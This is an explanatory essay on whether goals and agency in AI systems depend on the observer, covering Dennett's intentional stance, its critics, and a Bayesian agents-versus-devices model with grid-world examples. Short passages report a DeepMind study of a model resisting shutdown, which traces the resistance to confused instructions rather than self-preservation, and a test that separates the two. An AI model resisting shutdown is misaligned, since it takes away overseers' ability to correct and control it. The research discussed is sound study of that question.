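# Observer-relative definitions of agency and goal-directedness in AI systems

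## What it means for goals to depend on the observer

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour centres on bringing about some outcome. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that whether a system has a goal, or how strongly it pursues one, depends partly on who is describing it. People mostly talk about the goals of animals, companies, chess programs and language models as if they were properties of the things themselves, like mass, and these philosophers and researchers think this is wrong, or at least incomplete. Much of their work descends from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

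The observer is the person, program or idealised reasoner that predicts, models or measures the system. A goal attribution is observer-relative if its truth or degree changes with the observer while the system stays the same. It is observer-independent if all observers with the same facts about the system would agree on it.

### Two observers and a triangle

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) simulate a triangle that moves one cell at a time through a grid with walls. In one run, the triangle goes straight until it meets a wall, turns right and carries on. They remark that a viewer may be tempted to describe this as "it wants to avoid walls". They also describe the same behaviour without a goal, using the rule that the triangle turns right when there is a wall in front of it.

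Suppose two people watch the run. Ines has thought of the goal but not of the rule. At each wall, the goal rules out one of the four moves, pressing on into the wall, and gives her no reason to prefer any of the other three. She therefore gives the right turn a probability of 1/3, which is better than the 1/4 she would give it with no theory. Omar has thought of the rule and gives the right turn a probability of 99%. Neither has miscalculated, but Ines predicts the triangle best by assuming a goal, while Omar predicts it best by assuming a mechanism.

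Omar probably just knows more than Ines, and she would probably stop attributing the goal to the system if he told her the rule. But observers can also differ in ways that sharing information would not resolve, and distinguishing these two kinds of difference requires a few precise terms.

### The basic terms

A *system* is any part of the world that the observer singles out and treats as receiving inputs and returning outputs. The triangle's input is the kind of cell in front of it, and its output is its next move.

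A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation the system may face. For example, part of a policy might be "At a wall, turn right with probability 0.99, and split the rest among the other moves." A policy describes what a system does, or would do, but not why. Ines and Omar could therefore write down the same policy and still describe the triangle differently.

A *utility function* scores outcomes and so specifies what a system would be aiming at. In Orseau and colleagues' world of coloured balloons, for example, one utility function gives 1 for reaching the magenta balloon and 0 for everything else. To predict behaviour from a utility function, the observer must also assume something about how the system represents its surroundings. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) illustrates this with a pizza drone. The drone's goal is harmless, but its map mislabels a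 highway as the delivery address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic.

A *prior* is the set of weights an observer gives to its hypotheses before seeing the data. The program that Orseau and colleagues wrote starts with even odds between "this system pursues a goal" and "this system merely reacts", then divides the probability of the first equally among four possible goals, one for each balloon. Those four goals are an example of a *hypothesis class*, the set of goals, mechanisms or models that an observer can consider.

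*Negative log likelihood* measures how badly a model predicted, so lower scores are better. It is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened, with the sign changed. Levine calls it surprise. Omar gave a right turn 99%, so he scores 0.01 when it happens. Ines scores 1.10, and someone with no theory scores 1.39. The probabilities of successive moves multiply, so their logarithms add, and after ten walls the totals are about 0.1, 11.0 and 13.9.

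An observer's prior also affects which explanation she prefers. With the same numbers, suppose Ines now hears of the rule but starts out convinced that the goal is a million times more likely. After ten walls, the evidence favours the rule by a factor of about 53,000, so she still prefers the goal by roughly 19 to 1, and she switches to the rule at the thirteenth wall.

### What the attribution can depend on

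One source of disagreement is the observer's *limited ability to predict or plan*. *Vingean Agency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of ants in a house. Its author understands how the ants find food, and so doesn't much need to attribute a goal to them to predict their behavior. Someone without that understanding can still predict that the ants will reach the food. Yet even the author mostly thinks of the ants as simply finding food, because this takes less computation. An observer can also understand a mechanism completely and still lack the computation to predict it. A person given every number inside a large neural network could not do the arithmetic fast enough to predict the next output. The discussion under the essay adds the example of a car mechanic whose customer cannot foresee the mechanic's next action but can foresee that the car will be repaired. One reply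 there concludes that a system may look like an agent to an observer with little computing power but not to one with plenty.

Two observers with equal computing power and the same recording can still reach different conclusions if they differ in their *prior or hypothesis class*. Human observers have strong priors. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which simple patterns of motion gave people the impression of goals and intentions, and concludes that such attributions can come from the observer's dispositions rather than from any capacity of the system. Enough evidence can overturn a strong prior, as thirteen walls did with a prior of a million to one, but it can't lead an observer to a goal outside its hypothesis class. An observer that can only consider four balloons as goals will never infer the goal "avoid walls", however many walls there are.

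Two observers can also attribute different goals to the same system, without either model containing a false statement, if they choose different variables or draw the system's boundary differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) describes a mouse on a row of three squares that goes left or right, ends up in some position, and does or does not get the cheese. An observer who models the choice, the position and the cheese will conclude, given suitable experiments, that the mouse is after the cheese. If the observer leaves out the cheese, then by the paper's reasoning the position takes its place, and the mouse seems to be after a square.

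An observer must also decide where a system's boundary lies before asking what goals it has. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) borrows an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person wields a stick. For some activities it makes sense to count the stick as part of the person, and for others as part of the surroundings. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program built on a neural network could enclose the whole network and its random-number generator, or only the last few layers. The paper uses the term "frame" for the choice of boundary, variables, and what counts as a goal or as adaptation, and argues that every measurement of agency is relative to a frame.

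Finally, an attribution may depend on the observer's *purposes*. It is easy to find a goal that fits a system's behavior. A broken thermostat stuck at 20°C fits the goal of setting the temperature to 20°C, and a rock, as Abel and colleagues point out, fits the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Dismissing such goals as meaningless requires a further principle. A common one is usefulness, which depends on what the observer is trying to do. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) asks whether a mouse in a maze wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. Someone sealing a pantry only needs to know that the mouse wants food, while someone choosing bait for a trap needs a more specific answer. More computing power would not help either of them decide which description to use.

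An attribution is not observer-relative in the sense defined above if it differs between observers only because one has seen less than the other, since they would agree once they had the same facts. In another run by Orseau and colleagues, the triangle moves away from one balloon, and their program cannot determine where it is heading next. Once the triangle is inside the middle corridor, the program has enough evidence to identify the green balloon as the target with certainty, without any change in the observer.

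Sometimes getting the missing evidence requires an experiment rather than more observation. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest testing how the dog behaves when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is more likely to have learned a reflex.

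As Levine notes, the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world, and without further assumptions behaviour alone cannot distinguish between them, even in principle. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive theoretical limits on predicting an agent's behaviour in new settings from its past behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists conditions under which experiments could in principle identify a goal: the observer sees everything, the system maximises its utility perfectly and continues to do so in every new environment, and the observer can design those environments at will. Real cases fall well short of these conditions. When several goals still fit all the data, the choice between them often depends on the observer's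 prior.

### Five test cases

Writers on agency often return to the same few simple systems. Five of them are good tests of an account of goals, because their classification differs from one account to another.

The simplest example is a falling stone, which follows a parabola to the ground. An observer can compute the path from Newton's laws, or can suppose that the stone wants to reach the ground, but that supposition doesn't explain the shape of the path.

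Kenton and colleagues imagine a rock that blocks a pipe. The rock happens to be exactly the right size, and it holds back the water as well as any object made for the job would. If the pipe had been wider, the rock would not have been bigger.

The *thermostat* switches on a heater when the room is colder than the setting. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" both describe it, and they are about equally short. Levine observes that if the thermostat were wired to an air conditioner instead, it would respond to a cold room by cooling it further, and would keep doing so as the temperature dropped. Its designers would presumably have built it differently if they had known it would control an air conditioner.

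AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, contained a *policy network*, a neural network that takes a board position and returns probabilities for the next move. The full program combined this network with a search through possible continuations of the game. Without the search, the network still plays at a high level, though it only reacts to the current position. A description of its mechanism is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the goal "win at Go" takes three words.

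The last case is a *trained policy whose weights are frozen*. In reinforcement learning, a training program adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, so that its actions earn more reward. The developers then stop training and leave the weights unchanged. If someone later swapped the effects of "left" and "right", the policy would respond to each situation as before, but a new round of training would produce a different policy. An observer can therefore consider the policy alone or together with its training. Even the policy alone can seem to adapt, because its output changes with its input, or it can be seen as one fixed function.

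### Why the question arises for AI

Developers now rest part of their safety arguments on claims about goals. The discussion of sabotage in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the heading "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals", and in a document on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also wrote that it did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals" that would raise the risk. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a reported case of a model resisting shutdown and attributed it to confusion over which instruction had priority, not to a goal of self-preservation.

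Some evaluators study a model's goals by watching what it does across many situations. Others train a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the two methods assume different things about what a goal is, so they may give different answers about the same model. Evaluators can also assume less about language models than about animals. Smith and colleagues observe that one can usually assume an animal has a drive such as feeding or fleeing and infer its belief from its action, whereas with a language model both the goal and the belief are in doubt.

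## Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett developed his account of the intentional stance over several decades. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asks how someone playing chess against a computer could predict the computer's next move. He describes three methods, which he calls stances.

A player who takes the *physical stance* works out what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but a computer has too many parts for anyone to do it. People mostly take the physical stance towards computers when something has gone wrong, for example when a machine won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

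From the *design stance*, the player ignores the machine's materials and assumes it will work as its designers intended. Someone with a copy of the program could follow its instructions by hand and arrive at the same move. People predict what an alarm clock will do in the same way, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. These predictions fail if the device breaks.

From the *intentional stance*, the player also assumes that the design is good, and so expects the computer to make the best move given its goals, the rules and its information. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design stance. In *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007), Dennett treats the intentional stance as a special kind of design stance.

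Each stance takes less work than the one before it and can go wrong in more ways. The choice between them is practical. The same person might take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it.

### How to make an intentional prediction

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes how an observer uses the intentional stance to predict a system's behavior. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those desires if those beliefs are true. For example, if a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can predict which way the mouse will go without having read about maze experiments or knowing anything about its brain.

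These attributions depend on what the system "ought" to believe and desire, so Dennett gives rules for working that out. The observer should assume that the system believes every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie or a trick of the light. For people, the observer starts with basic desires such as survival, food and comfort, then adds desires for whatever the person believes will help to get them. The observer first assumes that the system is perfectly rational, then lowers that estimate as the system makes mistakes.

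Attributing beliefs and desires in this way is circular. A man's standing under a tree is evidence that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and the evidence that he wants to stay dry depends on what he believes. Dennett accepts the circularity but says that three things constrain it: what the creature needs to survive, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well.

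Intentional predictions are usually coarse. Dennett (1991) estimates in *Real Patterns* that in chess the stance can usually rule out only about 90% of the legal moves. That still helps a lot. In a position with 40 legal moves it leaves four, and if the program plays one of those, the observer's negative log likelihood falls from 3.69 to 1.39. An observer can also chain coarse predictions together to foresee a series of events. Dennett imagines the US secretary of state announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB. Anyone could predict that the president would meet the cabinet, that there would be a news conference, and that people would write to the newspapers about it, even though nobody could predict the exact words that followed.

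However, the observer has to work out the rational action and may not be able to. Dennett points out that a player who is worse than the computer at finding the best move can't predict the computer's move by assuming it will be the best one.

### The lectern and the thermostat

If an object has beliefs and desires whenever it behaves as a rational agent would, then every object seems to have them. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose it believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

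Dennett denies that the lectern is an intentional system because attributing a belief and a desire to it produces no new predictions. Everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and he chose the belief and desire to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance gives predictions that observers have no other practical way to get. His earlier paper sets two conditions for the stance to be useful: there is reason to think the system is well designed, and predicting its behavior from the design or physical stance is impractical.

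The thermostat is harder to classify. Saying that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer would correctly predict its behavior, but Dennett notes that the same mechanism, attached to other parts, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Nothing inside it is specifically about heat, so at most it "believes" that something is too low and "wants" it higher.

He then imagines improving the thermostat by giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to shop around for fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the same mechanism could do, until in practice its internal states can only be about the temperature of that room. Dennett finds no point at which real belief begins, and he thinks people are at the far end of the same scale.

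In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett proposes a stricter test, which he calls the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. Describing these behaviours as food-seeking identifies something they share with each other and not with the rest of what the animal does, which a physiological description probably wouldn't. On this test, attributing a goal to the thermostat adds nothing, since a single mechanism already accounts for everything it does. Bennett's test is a useful addition to Dennett's because even an observer who knows the mechanism perfectly can apply it.

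### What the Martians would miss

Dennett's test seems to make goals depend on human limitations. An engineer doesn't need the intentional stance to predict a thermostat, and a sufficiently clever being wouldn't need it to predict a person. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection to Dennett, imagining Martians who can calculate the closing value of the Dow Jones index days in advance by following every particle on Wall Street, without ever thinking of anyone as wanting or believing anything. If having beliefs means being predictable from the intentional stance by those who need it, then humans have beliefs relative to one another but not relative to the Martians.

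Dennett finds that conclusion intolerable and replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they predict how a stockbroker's fingers will move and his vocal cords will vibrate as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. He could have placed the order with countless other movements, or someone else could have placed it, and the market would have reacted in almost the same way. Martians who don't see this have missed a pattern, however good their forecasts are. Dennett compares them to someone who can describe one spark plug in detail but doesn't realise that a different device would also work in the same socket.

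Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who both hear a Mrs Gardner talking to her husband on the telephone. He is coming home within the hour with his boss and will pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. This success looks like magic to the Martian, who makes the same prediction only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the route.

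Dennett admits that the story has a flaw, since a Martian who competes with a human is already treating that human as having beliefs. He uses this flaw to argue that beings that communicate and make predictions can't avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves and each other. So the Martians must at least have the concept, even if they fail to apply it to humans.

It is less clear what the Martians lack, since they predict every event correctly. They could also discover that the broker's exact movements don't matter, by simulating a million variations and noting that the market does the same thing each time. But then they would have found the pattern, and the shortest way to say what the million cases have in common is that somebody ordered 500 shares. So a being with no predictive limits doesn't need to attribute goals to predict what will happen next, but it has a reason to attribute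 them if it wants to know which changes would make a difference, or what to expect of other brokers.

The argument is therefore evidence against the view that goals are only a shortcut for weak predictors, a view that one reply under the essay *Vingean Agency* came close to. It doesn't show that a Martian who cares only about the next event is making a mistake.

### When a pattern is real

*Real Patterns* defines precisely what the Martians are supposed to have missed. Dennett prints several pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In every row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, forming five black bars. Random noise then changes some of the dots. Sending such a picture one dot at a time takes 900 bits. Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete listing, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He takes the idea from the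 mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a random series as one with no description shorter than the series itself.

Suppose nine dots are wrong. The sender can state the rule for the bars and then list the exceptions. Picking out one dot in 900 takes about 10 bits, so listing all nine takes about 90 bits, and the message is far shorter than 900 bits.

If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing the 225 exceptions would take about 2,250 bits, and an observer who knew only this method would conclude that the bars were no help. Better codes use very little space for the common case of a dot that follows the rule. The best of them needs about 0.81 bits per dot, or 730 bits in total, plus the statement of the rule. So the bars were a real pattern, even though the observer didn't know how to use them. If noise flips each dot with a probability of one half, the pattern is gone and no code saves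 any bits on average.

The same calculation applies to Ines and Omar watching the triangle, because negative log likelihood is a description length in a different unit. Listing the triangle's moves at a hundred walls takes 200 bits with no theory, about 158 with Ines's goal and about 1.5 with Omar's rule. Each theory also takes some bits to state. If Ines can state hers in fewer than 42 bits, "avoid walls" is a real pattern in the triangle's behaviour, even though Omar's rule shortens the list much more.

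Dennett also considers a world whose complete physics anyone could learn in a minute. The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell goes off. An observer who applies this rule can predict everything perfectly. It is possible to build a chess-playing computer out of shapes in the grid, using something like ten trillion cells. An observer who realises this can predict the next stretch of the grid's history by looking for a good chess move, instead of updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. The prediction may be wrong, since the program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the machine, but it takes far less work.

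Dennett's 1971 paper says that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. This encourages people to read him, as they often do, as holding that whether something has goals depends on who is observing it. By 1981 he was explicitly discouraging that reading. He wrote that observers are free to take the intentional stance or not, but that how well it would work if they did is an objective fact. The 1991 definition goes further. It doesn't mention anyone's abilities, so the same descriptions exist whichever patterns an observer is able to notice.

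Observers still have to choose which variables to collect data on and which language to describe the data in. The choice of language has a limited effect, because switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, however much data there is.

### Two observers who are both right

The compression test allows more than one real pattern in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a complicated pattern and expects errors only 5% of the time. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich with much less effort, and that he couldn't do so by betting on an illusion.

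Dennett describes a case in which two observers, Jones and Brown, each have a theory of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. The theories mostly agree, and over the years they predict her behavior equally well, but they make different errors. At one point Brown's theory implies that Ella will kill herself and Jones's implies that she won't. If she does, Brown's prediction was right, but Jones can attribute his error to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Dennett argues that there may be no deeper fact about which theory describes Ella's real beliefs, and that the choice between them would be "up to the observer".

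Dennett contrasts this with the view of the philosopher Donald Davidson, who compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Jones and Brown, however, disagree about whether Ella will die, and a difference in scale alone can't produce a disagreement about facts.

By the definitions used here, "Ella intends to kill herself" is observer-relative, since Jones and Brown could have all the same facts and still disagree about it. "Brown's theory predicts Ella this well" is observer-independent. Dennett is a relativist about the first kind of statement when theories tie, but not about the second.

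How much this matters depends on how common ties are. Dennett thinks they are negligible in practice for human beings. He borrows an analogy with codebreaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy, in which a longer coded message is less likely to have two unrelated solutions. The argument is plausible for a person with a lifetime of varied behaviour, but less reassuring for a simple system that an observer has watched in only a few situations.

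### The five test cases

The intentional stance is no more useful for a falling stone than for a lectern, because "It wants to reach the ground" doesn't shorten the description Newton's laws give. But Dennett doesn't draw a sharp line around such cases. An electrician once told him that lightning wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second best, and this was a practical guide to protecting a water pump.

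Similarly, if the rock in the pipe had the goal of holding back the water, we would expect it to respond when the water found a way around it, and it wouldn't. The thermostat is close to the boundary because the rule for its switch is about as short as a statement of its goal. An observer who knows the rule gains almost nothing by attributing the goal to it.

AlphaGo's policy network is a much better candidate for the intentional stance. A description of its weights would be very long, whereas an observer who knows enough Go to tell which moves are good can rule out most legal moves by assuming that the network is trying to win. The stance applies even though the network doesn't search ahead, because it doesn't depend on how a system arrives at its actions.

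A trained policy with frozen weights can also have a goal in Dennett's sense, as long as the observer considers only situations like those in the policy's training. If someone swaps the effects of "left" and "right", the goal no longer predicts what the policy does. Dennett's richer thermostat would detect a change in its surroundings and adjust, and he treats this sensitivity as part of what separates sophisticated believers from simple ones. So the frozen policy ranks lower on his scale than the same policy still in training.

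### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block describes a machine that could hold an hour's conversation without any intelligence. The number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Suppose a huge team of programmers lists every one in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. It repeats this at every turn. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

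Block's main target is the behaviourist view that intelligence is a capacity to respond sensibly. But his machine is also a problem for Dennett's claim that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. An observer who treated the machine as Aunt Bertha would predict it well, so the example challenges the premise that predictable behaviour is sufficient for having beliefs, whatever produces that behaviour.

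One reply is that nobody could build the machine. If the person typing could choose from only 100 sentences at each turn, 50 turns would produce 10 to the power of 100 different conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dennett makes the related point that small increases in what a system has to handle tend to cause huge increases in its complexity, so a finite brain that copes with the world must have some very economical way of representing it. On this view, predictive success is excellent evidence that a system has rich internal organisation.

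Hanoch Ben-Yami gives a different reply in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005). He agrees that the machine isn't intelligent but argues that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not in its internal processes. If so, the case doesn't refute behaviourism.

Block anticipates the objection that every program displays only the intelligence of its programmers. He answers that a machine with its own methods for learning and solving problems would deserve the credit for what it did with them, whereas a programmer thought of each joke in the table beforehand. He compares the table to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, which produces brilliant games even if the player is a fool.

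The argument from size is good enough for real machines, since none of them passes by looking up every possible conversation, but it doesn't defend Dennett's claim as a definition. To defend the definition, he would have to accept that the lookup table has beliefs or add a condition about how a system works internally.

### Peacocke's remotely controlled body

In *Sense and Content* (1983), Christopher Peacocke imagines a human body with no brain, connected by radio to a computer on Mars. The computer stores a vast set of instructions specifying what a typical human would do after any history of experience. The body behaves exactly as a person would, so the intentional stance works perfectly on it. Peacocke thinks it has no beliefs or desires. He rejects the premise that anything that behaves predictably has them, regardless of how the behaviour is produced.

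This body is unusual in having a radio link and a list of instructions. The radio link can't disqualify it from having beliefs. In his story *Where Am I?* (1978), Dennett imagines that surgeons have moved his brain to a vat and connected it to his body by radio, and it seems clear that the person in the story still has beliefs. The list of instructions is Block's lookup table again, so it raises the same difficulty.

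A defender of Dennett can also say that Peacocke drew the boundary in the wrong place, and that the believer is the body together with the computer. This seems right, but it doesn't follow from Dennett's test, because the behaviour is equally predictable whether the observer attributes the goals to the body alone or to the body and computer together. The observer needs some other principle for choosing the boundary.

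### Searle's intrinsic intentionality

John Searle's objection is more fundamental. Intentionality, in philosophy, is the property of being about something, as a belief may be about the weather. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle holds that the mind or brain has intrinsic intentionality, while words have only derived intentionality, which they get from the minds of the people who use them. He also recognises a third category, in which people talk as if something had intentionality although it has none, as when they say that a lawn is thirsty.

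Searle disputes the premise that there is no further fact beyond how well an interpretation works. He thinks the thirsty person and the thirsty lawn differ in kind. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argues that running a program isn't enough for understanding, because a person could follow rules for answering questions in Chinese without knowing any Chinese. If a robot behaved just like a human, he says, people would naturally credit it with beliefs, but they would stop once they knew that a formal program explained its behaviour. Dennett takes the opposite view of the Martians, holding that even complete knowledge of the mechanism is no reason to withdraw the attribution.

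According to *Intentionality* (Allen, 1995), Dennett answers that human intentionality is derived too. In a 1987 essay, he imagines someone who wants to survive until the twenty-fifth century in a hibernation capsule and builds a robot to look after the capsule. The robot must find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots, and it may come to pursue things that its owner never thought of. Searle would say that its goals are still only derived from the owner's. Dennett replies that humans stand in the same relation to their genes, which natural selection shaped long before anyone had a plan, so if derived goals aren't real, human goals aren't either.

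To answer the reply, Searle needs to explain what brains have that the robot lacks. He says that brains have the right biological powers, but he doesn't identify those powers. Still, someone who is sure from their own experience that their thoughts are about things will find it hard to believe that this depends on an interpretation.

Whether a chess computer has beliefs or only stored information makes little difference to predicting its moves. Dennett remarks that a player who talks about the computer's beliefs will make the same predictions as one who talks about its stored information. The question matters more to someone who wants to know whether the computer has a mind.

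### Seeing a mind and predicting behaviour

Dennett's test is whether the intentional stance successfully predicts a system's behaviour, so it doesn't count in a system's favour that people readily see it as having a mind. Block gives the example of ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It searched for key words from a ranked list. "Father" ranked above "everybody", so if someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, the program would ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary nevertheless asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Thinking of ELIZA as a sympathetic listener would not have let her predict its replies almost word for word, as the list of key words would have.

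No one can predict a language model by reading a short list of rules, as they could with ELIZA, so the intentional stance has more opportunity to be useful. People's impressions are still weak evidence that the stance is useful because, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* argues, they can come from the observer's own dispositions.

To meet Dennett's standard, an attribution has to yield predictions that an alternative doesn't. Google DeepMind's work on shutdown resistance is an example. If a model resists shutdown because it wants to survive, it should keep resisting after the developers make clear that the shutdown instruction takes priority. If it resists because it is confused about which instruction to follow, as the researchers concluded, it should then comply.

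## Agents and devices as rival predictions

Dennett compares ways of predicting a system but doesn't say how to quantify the comparison. Orseau and colleagues give a method that a program can carry out. The observer writes down one set of hypotheses in which the system follows a mechanism and another in which it pursues a goal. The observer then calculates how probable the observed behaviour is under each set and uses Bayes' rule to get the probability that the system is an agent.

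### The two mixtures

The observer has a record of the system's input and output at each time step. Orseau and colleagues assume that the observer already knows the boundary between the system and its surroundings.

A *device* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible output, given the inputs and outputs so far. "Turn right at a wall" is one. The paper presents devices as a version of the physical stance and leaves out the design stance, although a rule like this is closer to a computer program than to a calculation from physics. The observer doesn't know which device it is watching, so it gives every device d a prior weight w(d), and the weights add up to 1. The device mixture is the weighted average of the probabilities that the devices gave to the actual outputs:

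M_device = Σ w(d) × P(outputs | inputs, d)

A device whose predictions keep coming true makes up a growing share of this average, so the mixture learns as the record gets longer.

The agent mixture averages over goals. To predict behaviour from a goal, the observer must first solve a planning problem. Given a utility function u and a model of the environment, the observer calculates how much utility each action can lead to in the long run, with later utility counting for less, and picks the best action or actions. This method is a form of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which searches for a reward that would explain observed behaviour.

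Few systems always take the best action, so the model agent is *epsilon-greedy*. With probability 1 − ε it takes a best action, choosing evenly if there are several, and with probability ε it takes one of the others at random. The observer doesn't know ε either, and averages over all values from 0 to 1. If exactly one action is best at each of T steps and the system takes it every time, the averaged probability comes to 1/(T + 1). An occasional mistake lowers it. Averaging again over goals gives the agent mixture:

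M_agent = Σ w(u) × P(outputs | inputs, u)

Finally, the observer gives each mixture a prior probability of one half. The halves cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

P(agent) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

The odds in favour of an agent are M_agent divided by M_device, so the log odds are the device's negative log likelihood minus the agent's.

P(agent) is better read as a score than as the probability of a hidden fact, such as whether a patient has measles. A value of 90% means that, after weighting by the observer's prior, descriptions in terms of goals made the behaviour nine times as probable as mechanical descriptions did. The paper holds that an observer can describe any physical system in either way. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, stress that the two kinds of description are both explanations of the same behaviour, not competing hypotheses.

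### The grid world

In the experiments with the triangle, a device has only two inputs: the kind of cell in front of the triangle (wall, empty, or one of the four balloon colours) and the triangle's last move. That makes 24 situations, and choosing one of four moves for each gives more than 100 trillion possible rules. The program avoids checking each rule by counting what the triangle has done in each situation. The first time a situation comes up, every move gets a probability of 1/4. Once the triangle has made the same move there n times without exception, that move gets a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4).

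The agent hypotheses use the whole map. For each balloon, the program calculates the best moves from every cell.

These choices matter even in very simple cases. Suppose the triangle moves right along an empty corridor for twenty steps, towards the only balloon in that direction. The device mixture gives this a probability of 1 in 1,771. The agent mixture gives it 1 in 84, which is 1/4 for the right balloon times 1/21 for twenty correct moves. The odds are 21 to 1 in favour of an agent, even though a device could produce the same path by following a very simple rule, "keep going". The agent mixture does better because it has to learn only one error rate, while the device mixture has to learn a separate probability for each possible move.

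The paper reports these negative log likelihoods for three of its paths:

| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | about 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | about 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | about 12 to 1 for a device |

The program also classifies the triangle as a device when it runs in circles and when it turns at walls.

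On the slow route, the triangle takes 66 steps to reach a balloon that is 36 steps away. The odds in favour of an agent are still higher than on the direct path, because there are more moves to observe. Neither mixture predicts the slow route well. Giving every move a probability of 1/4 would score 91.5, not much worse than the agent mixture's 72.04 (lower is better). On the random path, the same uniform guess would score 138.6 and beat both mixtures. The program still gives the random triangle a 92% probability of being a device, because agent and device are the only options. A high P(agent) therefore shows only that the agent mixture predicted the moves better than the device mixture did, even if both predicted them poorly.

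The odds also depend on how many goals the observer considers. If it had divided its prior evenly among about 3,800 goals instead of four, and the added goals had predicted the direct path badly, the odds of 940 to 1 would have fallen to even.

### A change of goal

In another run, the triangle heads for the magenta balloon, then turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. The device mixture scores 64.5 on this path. An agent mixture in which the triangle has a single goal throughout scores 92.1, because much of the path is a series of mistakes whichever balloon the observer takes as the goal. An observer with these two mixtures would conclude that the triangle is a device, with odds of about a trillion to one.

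The cognitive scientist Chris Baker and colleagues observed that people often change goals partway along a path. Orseau and colleagues therefore add hypotheses in which the goal can change, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. The agent mixture now scores 30.3, and the odds become about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent, although the path and the device hypotheses are unchanged.

Allowing for changes of goal adds little to the score if they are rare. A change at step 20 adds about 4.4, while guessing with no theory adds 1.4 at every step. One or two changes therefore add little compared with guessing the whole path, but if a triangle changed its goal at every step, guessing would predict its path better than goals would.

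The first observer was arguably wrong, because the change of goal is a real pattern by Dennett's compression test and this observer missed it. It would presumably change its mind if told that goals can change. But the device hypotheses can be improved too. "Take the shortest route to magenta for a while, then the shortest route to green" is also a mapping from inputs to outputs. The triangle's position follows from its past moves, so the general definition of a device allows this rule. The grid-world program leaves it out only because its devices have no input except the next cell and the last move. An observer that included this rule might well go back to calling the triangle a device.

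### Every possible program

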